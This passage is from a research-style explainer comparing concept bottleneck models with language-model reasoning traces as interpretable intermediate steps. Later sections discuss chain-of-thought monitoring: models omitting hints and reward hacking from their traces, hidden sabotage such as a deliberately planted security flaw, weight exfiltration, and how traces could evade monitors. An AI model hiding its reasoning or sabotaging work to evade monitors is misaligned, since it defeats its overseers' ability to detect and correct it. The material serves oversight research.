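# Concept bottlenecks and chain-of-thought as interpretable intermediate representations

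## How concept layers and reasoning traces work

Most neural networks turn an input into an output through internal numbers that mean nothing to a person looking at them. Concept bottleneck models and reasoning language models are partial exceptions, because both produce a readable intermediate step. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that first predicts features with human names, such as "black wings", and then predicts its label from those features. A reasoning language model writes ordinary text, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before it gives an answer or takes an action. A monitor, meaning a person or a second model that reads the intermediate step, can try to predict or judge the system's behaviour from it. Because the two systems work differently, this section follows one example of each from input to output.

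When a CBM classifies a photograph of a crow, an image network first turns the pixel values into 112 scores, one for each attribute on a fixed list, such as black wings, red wings or a certain beak shape. The score for black wings should be high and the score for red wings low. These 112 scores are the concept layer. A second, much smaller component receives only these scores, not the pixels. For each of 200 species, it multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the products. It then picks the species with the highest total.

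*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows two responses to a word problem: a cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more, so how many does it have? When the prompt contains a solved example that gives only its answer, the model answers 27. When the example also shows its working, the model writes 23 - 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, then answers 9. Those written steps are the trace, and anyone can check them. But unlike the crow's pixels, the question and its numbers are still part of the model's input when it produces the final 9.

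### The concept bottleneck model

The current form of the design, f(g(x)), comes from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020). The concept predictor g maps the input x to k numbers, one per concept, and the label predictor f maps those numbers to a prediction of the label y. Koh and colleagues cite face and animal recognisers from 2009 that already worked this way, but were later surpassed in accuracy by networks that predicted the label directly from pixels. They contributed a simple way to convert such a direct network, by resizing one layer to k units and adding a training penalty that pushes each unit towards its own concept. Every training example then needs an input, a label and a full set of concept annotations. The annotations aren't needed at test time, because g predicts the concept values.

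Koh and colleagues compare three ways of training the pair. In independent training, g learns to predict the true concepts from the inputs, f learns to predict the label from the true concepts, and the two meet only at test time, so nothing in f's training reflects the mistakes that g makes. Sequential training fits g in the same way and then fits f on g's predictions, which lets f adapt to those mistakes. Joint training fits both at once, by minimising

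loss = (error on the label) + λ × (sum of the errors on the k concepts).

The weight λ sets how much concept errors count in the training loss. As λ shrinks towards zero, the concept term disappears, leaving an ordinary end-to-end network, which Koh and colleagues call the standard model. As λ grows, joint training approaches sequential training. In between, the label error also affects g, so training can move the concept values away from the true concepts when that reduces the label error. A low λ therefore allows leakage, in which concept values carry extra information about the label.

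Models also differ in whether f receives hard concepts, which are yes or no, or soft concepts, which are real numbers. The sequential and joint bird models use soft concepts in the form of logits, raw scores that can take any real value. When Koh and colleagues passed f probabilities between 0 and 1 instead, the joint model's species error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. They suspect that squashing the scores into this range makes training harder.

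### What the concept layer costs in accuracy

The bird photographs come from a dataset called CUB, which has 11,788 pictures of 200 species. Crowdworkers with no special knowledge of birds annotated the attributes, and they disagreed over such things as whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues cleaned up the labels by majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labeled "black wings". They then kept the 112 attributes, out of 312, that were present in at least ten species. Because of the majority vote, a "true concept" in the bird data is a fact about the species, and a crow photographed with its wings out of view is still labeled "black wings". A monitor who takes the concept layer as a report of what is visible in the picture would sometimes be wrong, even if g made no errors.

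The second dataset contains 36,369 knee x-ray observations from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of patients who have knee arthritis or are at risk of it. The label is a severity grade from 0 to 3. The ten concepts are findings such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Radiologists scored these findings for each image, and they also use them to assign the grade.

The standard model has no concept layer, so for comparison Koh and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple models that predict each concept from the standard model's internal activations. The knee figures are root mean square errors, roughly the typical size of an error, and the bird figures are the share of predictions that were wrong.

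| Model | Knee grade error | Knee concept error | Bird species error | Bird concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard | 0.441 | 0.680 (probe) | 17.5% | 9.3% (probe) |

On the knee data, the concept layer doesn't reduce accuracy, and the sequential and joint models do slightly better than the standard one. On the bird data, all three concept models are less accurate than the standard one. Koh and colleagues describe the accuracies as comparable, which seems fair for the joint model, 2.4 percentage points behind, but generous for the other two, which are more than 6 points behind. The joint model got that close with λ set to 0.01, so an error on any one concept counted a hundredth as much as an error on the species. Its training therefore had the most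 freedom to distort the concepts.

The error rates on the bird concepts make the predictions look more accurate than they are. A typical attribute is absent about nine times in ten, so a predictor that always output "no" would be wrong only about 10% of the time. The F1 score is a better measure because it gives no credit for correct "no" predictions, and the bottleneck models still score clearly higher on it, with 0.92 against 0.77 for the probes.

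On the knee task, a sequential model trained on about a quarter of the data matched the standard model trained on all of it. Koh and colleagues also trained models on images with each bird species pasted onto its own type of background, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The standard model misidentified 62.7% of the birds, compared with between 48% and 50% for the concept models. Several species share any given attribute, so the attribute appears against many backgrounds and the network is less likely to associate it with a particular one. Koh and colleagues do not expect this robustness to hold for an arbitrary set of concepts.

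The main appeal of concept bottleneck models is that people can inspect and change the concepts behind a prediction, rather than that the models are accurate. Koh and colleagues begin with a radiologist who wants to know whether the model graded a knee as severe because it detected a bone spur, and who might want to change that value and see how the grade responds. In their tests, correcting concepts by hand usually improved the predictions. However, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) object in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that a unit that predicts a concept may also encode other things, so it is unclear whether users should trust the concept layer.

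### How a language model writes a trace

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for every possible next token from the sequence so far. A sampling procedure draws one, appends it, and feeds the longer sequence back into the model. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes this as a row of copies of one network, each taking as input the prompt and all the tokens that earlier copies produced. The model generates the reasoning trace and the answer through this same process, usually with a pair of tags marking where the trace begins and ends.

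Writing down intermediate results helps a model because each pass through the network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can do in a row. Once the model has written "3" as the result of 23 - 20, the next pass can start from 3. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, compare the trace to working memory. In a Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all frontier models, a result from the late layers can get back to the early ones only through tokens.

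None of this takes the prompt away. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, draw the arrangement as a small graph, with X for the prompt, Z for the trace and O for the output:

X → Z, and (X, Z) → O.

The corresponding graph for a CBM is a single line from input to concepts to label. In the language model's graph, the prompt also has its own arrow to the output. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) gives this arrow as the reason a chain of thought does not guarantee a faithful account of how the model reached its answer. The 9 in the apple problem might come from the 3 + 6 in the trace, or the network might compute it internally from the three numbers in the question, and the text would look the same in both cases.

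Wei and colleagues ran early tests of whether the content of a reasoning trace affects the answer, using LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters. In one test, they replaced the trace with a row of dots as long as the equation the problem called for, to see whether extra tokens alone would help. In another, they had the model write its reasoning after the answer, where it could not contribute. Both versions scored about as well on math word problems as using no trace. So the content of the text before the answer helped that model on those problems, though the results fall far short of showing that the answers depended on nothing else.

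### From a prompting technique to reasoning models

Wei and colleagues put eight worked examples in the prompt, without training the model. This raised the score of Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a benchmark of math word problems. Clear gains appeared only at around 100 billion parameters, and most models below 10 billion got worse, since small models tended to write fluent but illogical steps. Problems that needed a single step gained little or nothing. Wei and colleagues credit earlier work by Ling and colleagues (2017), who used natural-language rationales to solve math word problems, and Nye and colleagues (2021), whose models predicted a program's intermediate results line by line before its final output. All three papers aimed to improve answers. Wei and colleagues also list readability among the technique's attractions, calling the trace an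 "interpretable window", but they add that a full account of the computations behind an answer remains an open question.

The next step was to train models to reason this way. In reinforcement learning, a model generates attempts, each attempt receives a reward, and training adjusts the weights to make high-reward attempts more likely. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, which the company had trained this way on a large scale. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, o1 averaged 74%, while GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, scored 12%.

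OpenAI gave few details of the method. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, published a recipe. For each question their model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, samples 16 responses, each consisting of a trace and an answer. A rule checks whether the final answer is correct, by comparing it with the known solution or by running test cases on the code, and whether the trace sits between the right tags. Each response then gets a score relative to its group:

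advantage = (its reward - the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Training makes the tokens in above-average responses more probable and those in below-average responses less probable. This includes the tokens in the reasoning trace, although the reward does not depend on what the trace contains. During training, the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew steadily longer.

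The traces also became harder to read, with English and Chinese mixed in a single trace. For the follow-up model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward for the share of words in the target language, which slightly lowered performance. This suggests that when training rewards only correct answers, the traces that lead to the best performance may not be the most readable.

Korbak and colleagues compare the trace under such training to the network's internal activations, because the reward shapes it only through its contribution to the final answer. People can still read the trace, mostly because the model first learned to write from a vast amount of human text. This is fortunate, because researchers developed the trace to improve capability and only later used it for monitoring. OpenAI hid o1's raw traces from users and showed them a summary, citing user experience, competitive advantage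 and the option of monitoring the traces later. Koh and colleagues, by contrast, designed the concept layer for a human reader from the start, which required annotating every training example.

### The parts side by side

| | Concept bottleneck model | Reasoning language model |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the step | The concept predictor g | The language model itself |
| Who reads it | The label predictor f; a person who wants to inspect or edit it | The same model, as it writes the answer; a monitor; users, sometimes only in summary |
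| Vocabulary | Fixed: k named concepts | Open: any text |
| Ground-truth labels for the step | Yes, for every training example | None when the reward depends on the outcome alone |
| Form | Numbers, one per concept | Tokens, as many as the model produces |
| Weights | Separate for g and f, even in joint training | Shared between trace and answer |
| What the output depends on | The concept layer only | The prompt and the trace |

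The difference in labels may matter most to a monitor. Koh and colleagues can report that a bird model gets 3% of its concepts wrong because each photograph has annotations to compare against. A reasoning trace has no such list of correct intermediate thoughts. A reader can check its arithmetic, but even correct arithmetic may not have affected the answer.

### Mutual information

Researchers in both fields measure what an intermediate step gives away with a quantity from information theory. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and covers it. Heads and tails are equally likely, and information theory calls that amount of uncertainty one bit. A friend has peeked and reports the result. If the friend is always right, the report removes all of the uncertainty, and the mutual information between coin and report is one bit. If the friend is wrong one time in ten, it drops to about 0.53 bits, and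 if the friend is merely guessing it is zero. In symbols, with H for uncertainty,

I(O; Z) = H(O) - H(O | Z),

where O is the thing in question, Z is the report, and the bar means "once one has learned".

Conditional mutual information asks what the report adds for somebody who already has other information. Imagine that a mirror has already shown you the coin. The friend's report still matches it every time, so the mutual information between coin and report is still one bit, but to you the report is worth nothing. Write X for what you already had, and the formula becomes

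I(O; Z | X) = H(O | X) - H(O | X, Z).

Anwar and colleagues use this quantity to measure what a trace adds beyond the prompt, with X as the prompt, Z as the trace and O as the output. A trace that only repeats the question scores zero. So does any trace, however useful to the model, if the prompt alone determines the model's answer. The same formula works for a concept layer. If X is the true concepts, Z the predicted concept values and O the label, it measures how much the predicted values reveal about the label that the true concepts do not.

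A signal can also become more informative when other information is known. If two fair coins are tossed, seeing either one alone tells you nothing about whether they match. Once you have seen the first, the second determines the answer, so the mutual information between the second coin and the answer, conditional on the first, is one bit. Checking concept values one at a time can therefore miss information that several of them carry together.

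Mutual information also doesn't depend on how hard a message is to read. If a friend reports the toss in a cipher you cannot break, the message still counts as one bit.

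## When the intermediate step is a real bottleneck, and what goes around it

A CBM's label predictor receives only the concept scores, whereas a language model can still draw on the question when it answers. Conditional mutual information turns this difference into a formula. Write X for the input, Z for the intermediate step and Ŷ for the system's output. The step is a bottleneck when

I(X; Ŷ | Z) = 0.

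In words, once you know the intermediate step, learning the input tells you nothing more about the output. A CBM of the form f(g(x)) meets this condition by construction, because f computes the label from Z alone. For a language model the quantity can be well above zero, because two different prompts can produce the same trace but different answers.

A step can easily meet the condition without helping a monitor. In an image classifier built as a plain stack of layers, every layer is a bottleneck in this sense, but a person can't interpret its numbers. A step that copied the whole input would also qualify. So a monitor also needs to know what the step contains, and CBM researchers have separate conditions for that.

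### Complete, sufficient and minimal

Completeness is a property of the concept list rather than of the model. With Y for the true label and C for the true concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, writes it as

I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0.

If the concept list leaves out "scales", the concepts can't settle whether an animal is a reptile, however accurately the model predicts them. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, use a test case where the shortfall is easy to calculate. CIFAR-100 is a set of photographs in 100 classes, grouped into 20 superclasses of five, and only the superclasses serve as concepts. Someone who knows only the superclass has to guess among five classes and will be right 20% of the time. Identifying one of 100 equally common classes takes about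 6.6 bits. The superclass supplies 4.3 of them, and the other 2.3 have to come from the picture.

Having a complete concept list and having a bottleneck are independent properties. A model with a complete list might still ignore the concepts altogether if it has a second connection from picture to label. A strict CBM trained on the superclasses has a bottleneck but an incomplete list, so it must either predict labels badly or get the missing 2.3 bits through in some other form.

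Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega explain how a strict CBM can do the latter, using two terms that apply to a single concept value. A value Z_j is sufficient if it holds all the information about its concept C_j. It is minimal if it holds only that, or in symbols

I(Z_j; X | C_j) = 0.

For the crow, minimality means the photograph affects the black-wings score only through whether the wings are black. Two photographs of black-winged birds should get the same score, apart from random noise. Ordinary CBM training optimizes each score to predict its concept, but does nothing to prevent the score from also encoding other information about the photograph.

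In one experiment, Almudévar and colleagues used pictures generated from a few known factors and left two of them off the concept list. An ordinary CBM still identified the object's shape 99.9% of the time. When they added a training penalty strong enough to remove the extra information from the concept values, accuracy fell to 24.9%, although the concept predictions stayed perfectly accurate. The ordinary CBM had no path around its concept layer, so the information behind its higher accuracy must have passed through the concept values.

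A strict CBM therefore prevents information from bypassing the intermediate step, but that step can still carry information that a reader doesn't see. With a reasoning trace, the model can also use the prompt directly when it answers, and the text may carry more information than a reader gets from it.

### Why the formula needs a causal test

Suppose one image network feeds two components, one that predicts concepts and another that predicts the species. This multi-task model outputs "black wings" and "crow", and a user couldn't tell it from a CBM by the output alone. But the species component doesn't use the predicted concepts, so changing "black wings" to "red wings" would leave "crow" unchanged.

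The formula usually detects this, because two pictures with identical concept predictions can get different species predictions. But it might fail on the bird data, where the majority vote makes each concept a fact about the species. Zabounidis and colleagues found that a label predictor given the true concepts picks the right species 99% of the time. If a multi-task model gets both the concepts and the species right, its concept predictions almost determine its species prediction, so I(X; Ŷ | Z) is near zero even though the model has no connection between the two.

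Reasoning traces can produce the same false result. For example, a model may already be set to answer 9 when it finishes reading the apple problem. It then writes a derivation ending in "the answer is 9", but it would have output 9 whatever the derivation contained. A reader can predict the output perfectly from the trace, so the information condition holds even though the trace had no effect on the output.

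Mutual information measures only whether the intermediate step and the output vary together, and here they do because the same input produced both. Testing whether the step causes the output requires an intervention. With a real bottleneck, the output stays the same if you change the input but hold the step fixed, and it should change if you hold the input fixed and change the step in a way that matters. The multi-task model fails both tests, and so does the model that had already arrived at 9.

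In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues define a trace as faithful only if it causally affects the answer. If replacing an assertion in the argument with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged, they regard the assertion as irrelevant. Espinosa Zarlenga uses concept interventions similarly, to distinguish a model that uses its concepts from one that merely outputs them beside the label. Such tests need some care with traces. If a researcher changes the last line to "the answer is 8" and the model outputs 8, the last line had an effect, but the derivation above it may have had none.

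### Bypasses that designers add on purpose

Some concept models fail the bottleneck condition by design. Their label predictor has the form f(ĉ, ψ(x)), where ĉ is the predicted concepts and ψ(x) is a set of additional unnamed, unannotated numbers that the network computes from the input. Researchers call these models hybrid or residual CBMs, and ψ(x) the residual or side channel.

Designers add the residual because concept lists are rarely complete. Annotating every training example is expensive, and it's hard to know in advance which concepts a task will need. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that automatic methods for generating concepts haven't solved this, since models built on them still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. When he trained on only 22 of the bird concepts, a strict CBM with independent training identified 47.6% of the birds, while a hybrid with 500 extra unnamed units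 identified 73.3% and predicted the named concepts about as well.

To test whether such a model still uses its concepts, Zabounidis and colleagues replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, then with those of another randomly chosen picture. They also randomised the residual. The figures are label accuracies.

| Data and model | Unchanged | True concepts | Another picture's concepts | Random residual |
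|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, strict CBM | 11% | 20% | 1% | – |
| CIFAR-100, residual | 60% | 72% | 59% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100, residual with overlap penalty | 60% | 83% | 8% | 11% |
| Birds, strict CBM | 75% | 99% | 2% | – |
| Birds, residual | 79% | 93% | 75% | 4% |
| Birds, residual with overlap penalty | 76% | 96% | 19% | 44% |
| Knees, strict CBM | 69% | 96% | 39% | – |
| Knees, residual | 72% | 78% | 67% | 46% |
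| Knees, residual with overlap penalty | 67% | 94% | 40% | 66% |

On CIFAR-100, the residual raised accuracy from 11% to 60%, and giving the model the wrong concepts then lowered it by only one percentage point. Someone reading the concept layer would learn almost nothing about why the model chose its label. The bird result is worse in a way, because the concept list is nearly complete and the residual added only four points, yet the model still reached 75% accuracy with another bird's concepts. Supplying the true concepts improved accuracy in all of these models, so a designer who ran only that test would conclude that the concepts were working as intended.

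The overlap penalty discourages the residual from repeating what the concepts contain. With it, the CIFAR-100 model keeps its 60% accuracy but falls to 8% when given the wrong concepts. On the bird and knee datasets, the penalty lowers accuracy by three and five points, respectively, compared with the plain residual. A model with a side channel can therefore still depend on its concepts, but ordinary training does not favor the concepts over the side channel.

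Espinosa Zarlenga gets a similar improvement by adding a different term to the training loss, the label error that remains when someone fills in all the true concepts. For each species, he compared the five largest weights of his 73.3% hybrid, which has this term, with those of the strict CBM, and on average 4.3 of the five matched. Two strict CBMs trained from different random starting points matched on 4.5, while a hybrid without the extra term matched on only 2.0. He argues that if the strict model counts as interpretable, so should the hybrid, and that a partial explanation is still useful. He adds that when the concept list is incomplete, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions.

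That last claim seems wrong, at least for a monitor's purposes. A strict CBM whose 22 concept values carry no extra information would misclassify many birds, but those values would account for everything it outputs, including the mistakes. The hybrid's 500 unnamed units could each have a small weight and together outweigh the concepts, and comparing the five largest weights wouldn't reveal this. The hybrid is the better choice for someone who mainly wants the right species, but someone who needs to rule out a hidden influence on the decision has more reason to accept the strict CBM's lower accuracy.

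### Influences that models leave out of their traces

A language model resembles a hybrid CBM whose side channel is the entire prompt. This channel comes with the way language models generate text, whereas a hybrid CBM's is added to recover lost accuracy. To test whether the channel matters, researchers add something to the prompt that should be irrelevant, check whether it changes the answer, and then look for any mention of it in the trace.

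Turpin and colleagues (2023) established the method on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, which wrote traces because they were prompted to. In one version, they reordered the options in multiple-choice prompts so that the correct one was always in the same position. As Barez and colleagues recount, the models then often picked the option in that position and argued for it in detail, even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks, and the models never mentioned the ordering in their traces.

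Those models had no special training in reasoning, so reasoning models might do better. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They inserted six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in the trace 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young (2026), summarizing the study in *Lie to Me*, writes that traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. Chen and colleagues also tested reward hacking, in which reinforcement learning leads a model to exploit hints for reward, and found that the models mentioned those hints less than 2% of the time.

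Young repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, the newest from early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. One hint cited a Stanford professor, another claimed the model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation, and a third gave an answer supposedly obtained by breaking into the answer key. With the five hints that added text, the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each trace acknowledged relying on the hint.

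The overall rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model uses per token explained almost none of the variation. Some of the switches probably happened by chance, and in those cases a trace that didn't mention the hint was accurate. But a sixth hint, which only reordered the options, moved 186 of 5,976 answers to the target, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the roughly 3,100 omissions.

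These figures are much higher than Chen and colleagues' results, but they don't establish progress. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, against 39% in the earlier test of nominally the same model. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment, and that the provider may have updated the model. A different automatic classifier put the overall rate at 82.6% on the same 10,276 cases. A disclosure rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the hints were worded and how acknowledgment was scored.

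The differences between hints within Young's study are more informative. Models acknowledged the supposed earlier conversation in 35.5% of cases, the professor in 53.9%, and the stolen answer key in 79.4%. It's somewhat reassuring that they disclosed the most suspicious hint most often. Cornish and Rogers, whose experiment Young describes, found a more extreme split when they gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1. The model reported harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2%. Young also ran a cruder keyword count, which found some mention of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers, so someone who sees only the answer would miss most of these mentions.

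A missing acknowledgment isn't proof of a bypass, though. The hint may act on the answer directly, which would be a bypass, or it may lead the model to write an argument for the hinted option and then take its answer from that argument. In the second case, the trace could fully satisfy the bottleneck condition and still omit the reason the model argued for that option. Hint tests can't distinguish between the two cases. Barez and colleagues describe one example where researchers looked inside the network. The prompt contained a trigonometry problem and the hint "the answer is 4", and the model invented arithmetic that ended in 4. The researchers found that the written steps had little effect on the answer and that the hint had determined it.

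Another approach is to measure how many steps in a trace the answer depends on. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary when general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus classified the sentiment of reviews or solved school mathematics problems. For OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, between 74% and 88% of the steps were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24% were on medical questions. How much an answer depends on the written steps evidently varies with both the model and the task.

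### The argument that hard tasks need the trace

All of these experiments use questions that a model might answer without writing anything down, especially when the prompt contains a suggested answer. Korbak and colleagues distinguish a model's propensity to reason in the trace from its necessity to do so. Hint tests mostly show that the propensity is unreliable. The case for monitoring dangerous behaviour can rest on necessity instead, and it has four premises:

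1. The most severe harms, such as a model copying its own weights out of a company without anyone noticing, require long planning and reasoning.
2. Long reasoning requires working memory.
3. In a Transformer, a chain of steps too long for one pass through the layers can continue only by way of written tokens.
4. People can understand those tokens.

If all four hold, a model can't carry out the worst actions without putting some of the relevant reasoning where a monitor can read it.

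The third premise is the firmest because it follows from the architecture, but it would fail for a different architecture. Researchers have already built models that do more of their serial reasoning in internal activations. The fourth premise is only an observation about current models. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a model could in principle use words with meanings nobody else can decode.

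They treat the first premise as an open question. Actions that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection probably need extended reasoning. But as companies hand AI systems more high-stakes work, a system could do serious damage with a single bad decision that takes no planning.

The premises also imply only that some of the reasoning appears in the trace, which may not include the harmful part a monitor needs to see. Suppose a model is writing a complicated program and intends to leave a security flaw in it. Designing the program may take hundreds of written steps, but deciding to omit one check might take a single forward pass, so a reader would see pages of competent engineering. Korbak and colleagues accept that the incriminating reasoning could stay hidden even on a hard task.

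The argument also gets weaker as models improve, because "hard" means hard for a particular model to do without writing. In 2022, PaLM did far better on the GSM8K word problems with a trace than without one. The general-purpose models in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* solved problems from the same benchmark, and most of their individual steps made no difference. These models may still have needed a trace, since a model may be able to reconstruct a missing step from the surrounding ones or from the question. But the result fits Korbak and colleagues' expectation that fewer tasks will require a trace as models learn to do more complex reasoning in their activations. They recommend testing how well each model reasons without writing. A developer who relies on the necessity argument would have to repeat such tests for every new model, on tasks that resemble the harms in question.

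### Hiding the prompt from the answering step

In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) remove the direct connection from prompt to answer. They train a language model to read the question and write a trace of limited length, for instance 100 tokens on GSM8K. The trace then replaces the question in the input, and the same model predicts the answer from the trace alone. The method is called "Markovian" because what comes next depends only on the current state.

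The training reward is

reward = ln p(answer | trace) − ln p₀(answer | trace₀),

where p is the probability that the model in training gives to the correct answer, and p₀ and trace₀ come from an untrained copy. A trace earns a high reward if it makes the correct answer much more probable than the untrained copy's trace does. A further penalty keeps the traces close to what the original model would write, which discourages private codes.

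For comparison, Viteri and colleagues trained a second version in the same way but left the question visible throughout. These are the accuracies on their five question-answering tasks:

| Task | Before training | Question hidden | Question visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |
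| SVAMP (simpler word problems) | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% |
| Adding fifteen numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |

Hiding the question lowers accuracy by 3.6 points on average, but by 13 on MMLU. When the researchers corrupted the traces, the version with the hidden question generally lost more accuracy, as expected if it depends more on the trace.

Like a strict CBM, this model meets the bottleneck condition by construction, and it has a similar weakness. The model could work out the answer while reading the question, then write a plausible derivation that ends with that answer. The answering step would then take the answer from the trace, although the derivation had played no part in producing it. Viteri and colleagues say their method ensures that the trace is sufficient for the answer, but they do not claim that it mirrors the model's internal computation. They think the length limit and the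 penalty make such after-the-fact derivations unlikely in practice.

The evidence on this is mixed. Traces written by the trained Llama model also helped other models predict the GSM8K answers, including GPT-2, which is far too small to decode a sophisticated hidden message. That is good evidence against a private code, but it does little to show whether the model found the answer before writing the trace, because GPT-2 could also use a trace that simply states the result. The addition task is more convincing. Before training, the model would list the numbers and give a wrong total. Afterwards it wrote running sums, such as 6 + 89 = 95 and then 95 + 38 = 133. It had almost never solved these problems before training, so it probably couldn't add fifteen numbers while reading them and needed the written sums to find the total. Hiding the question also kept it from bypassing the trace when it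 gave its answer.

Lyu and colleagues (2023) have a language model translate the question into a program. The answer comes only from running that program, so the program is a real bottleneck that anyone can inspect. However, a model could still write a program that just prints an answer it had already worked out. The approach also works only for questions that can be expressed as code, which rules out most open-ended work.

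Hiding the prompt may also be impractical for tasks with long inputs. Viteri and colleagues worked with models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters and with questions short enough to summarise in 50 to 150 tokens. An agent editing a large codebase would have to copy into its trace everything about the code that its next action might depend on. Anything it left out would be unavailable when it acted, and the more it copied, the more text a monitor would have to read.

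## Leakage through concept values

Even when nothing can bypass the concept layer, the concept values can carry extra information. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with a CBM that worked even though its concepts were deliberately chosen to be useless for the task.

### Odd and even digits

Mahinpei and colleagues trained a CBM on MNIST, a collection of pictures of handwritten digits. The model had to tell odd digits from even ones using two concepts, "is it a 4" and "is it a 5". They left every 4 and 5 out of the data and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. The true answer to both questions was therefore "no" for every picture, so predictions based only on the true answers would be right 50% of the time.

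The CBM classified 69% of the pictures correctly. Mahinpei and colleagues had trained it sequentially, so the concept predictor was trained without the odd-or-even labels and was not rewarded for conveying them. It had only learned to answer "no", but each answer was a probability that varied slightly between pictures, and the label predictor learned to use these differences.

Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, closely repeated this experiment with the digits 3 and 4. Their CBM scored 67.3% with soft concepts and 50.5% with hard concepts, where each probability is rounded to yes or no. They also tested it with all ten digits, where the concepts have some legitimate use. Knowing whether a digit is a 3 or a 4 determines the label for two of the ten digits and leaves a 50% guess for the other eight, so the expected accuracy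 is 20% + 40% = 60%. Hard concepts gave 59.6%, while soft concepts gave 64.2%.

### What a probability carries besides the concept

A classifier for 4s in effect divides the space of possible pictures with a surface, with the 4s on one side and everything else on the other. The probability it outputs depends on how far a picture lies from that surface. Two pictures can both be clearly "not a 4" and still get different probabilities because one lies closer to the surface. The distance depends on the whole picture, so it can vary with features that have nothing to do with 4s.

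Lockhart and colleagues illustrate this with four clusters of points on a plane. The concept is whether a point lies above the horizontal axis, and the labels alternate as you go up. Suppose the concept predictor simply converts a point's height into a probability with the usual S-shaped function:

| Height of cluster | Label | Soft concept | Hard concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | A | 0.12 | no |
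| −1 | B | 0.27 | no |
| 1 | A | 0.73 | yes |
| 2 | B | 0.88 | yes |

The hard concept doesn't help predict the label, because "yes" and "no" each contain one cluster from each class. The soft concept separates all four clusters. In the experiment, the clusters overlapped somewhat, and the CBM scored 85.6% with soft concepts and 49.5% with hard ones.

Something similar happens with the digits. Mahinpei and colleagues found the single direction along which the pictures vary most, and a picture's position along it alone predicted whether the digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy. The "is it a 4" score correlated with that position at −0.72, and the "is it a 5" score at −0.67. So the scores for the two useless concepts roughly measured a feature that happens to separate odd digits from even ones.

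How much information leaks depends on design choices that readers of the concept layer are unlikely to ask about. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this on an artificial dataset with three concepts, where the true concepts predicted the label correctly 74.5% of the time. The predicted concepts did so 95.9% of the time as raw scores and 89.5% when squashed to between 0 and 1. They warn against treating a CBM's accuracy as evidence that its concepts matter to the label. For example, a predicted probability of "increased tremors" might predict Parkinson's disease very well in a dataset where tremors themselves had little to do with the disease.

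### Two concepts doing the work of three

Leakage can also supply information missing from the concept list. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues drew three independent numbers, u, v and w, each equally likely to be positive or negative. The label is "yes" when at least two of them are positive. The model's input is a set of seven scrambled functions of the three numbers, and its only concepts are "u is positive" and "v is positive", so no concept covers w.

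The true concepts settle the label whenever u and v have the same sign, which is half the time. Otherwise w decides, and someone without w has to guess. The best possible accuracy is therefore 50% + 25% = 75%, which a network trained on the true concepts reached. (Mahinpei and colleagues put the maximum at about 83%, which looks like a slip.)

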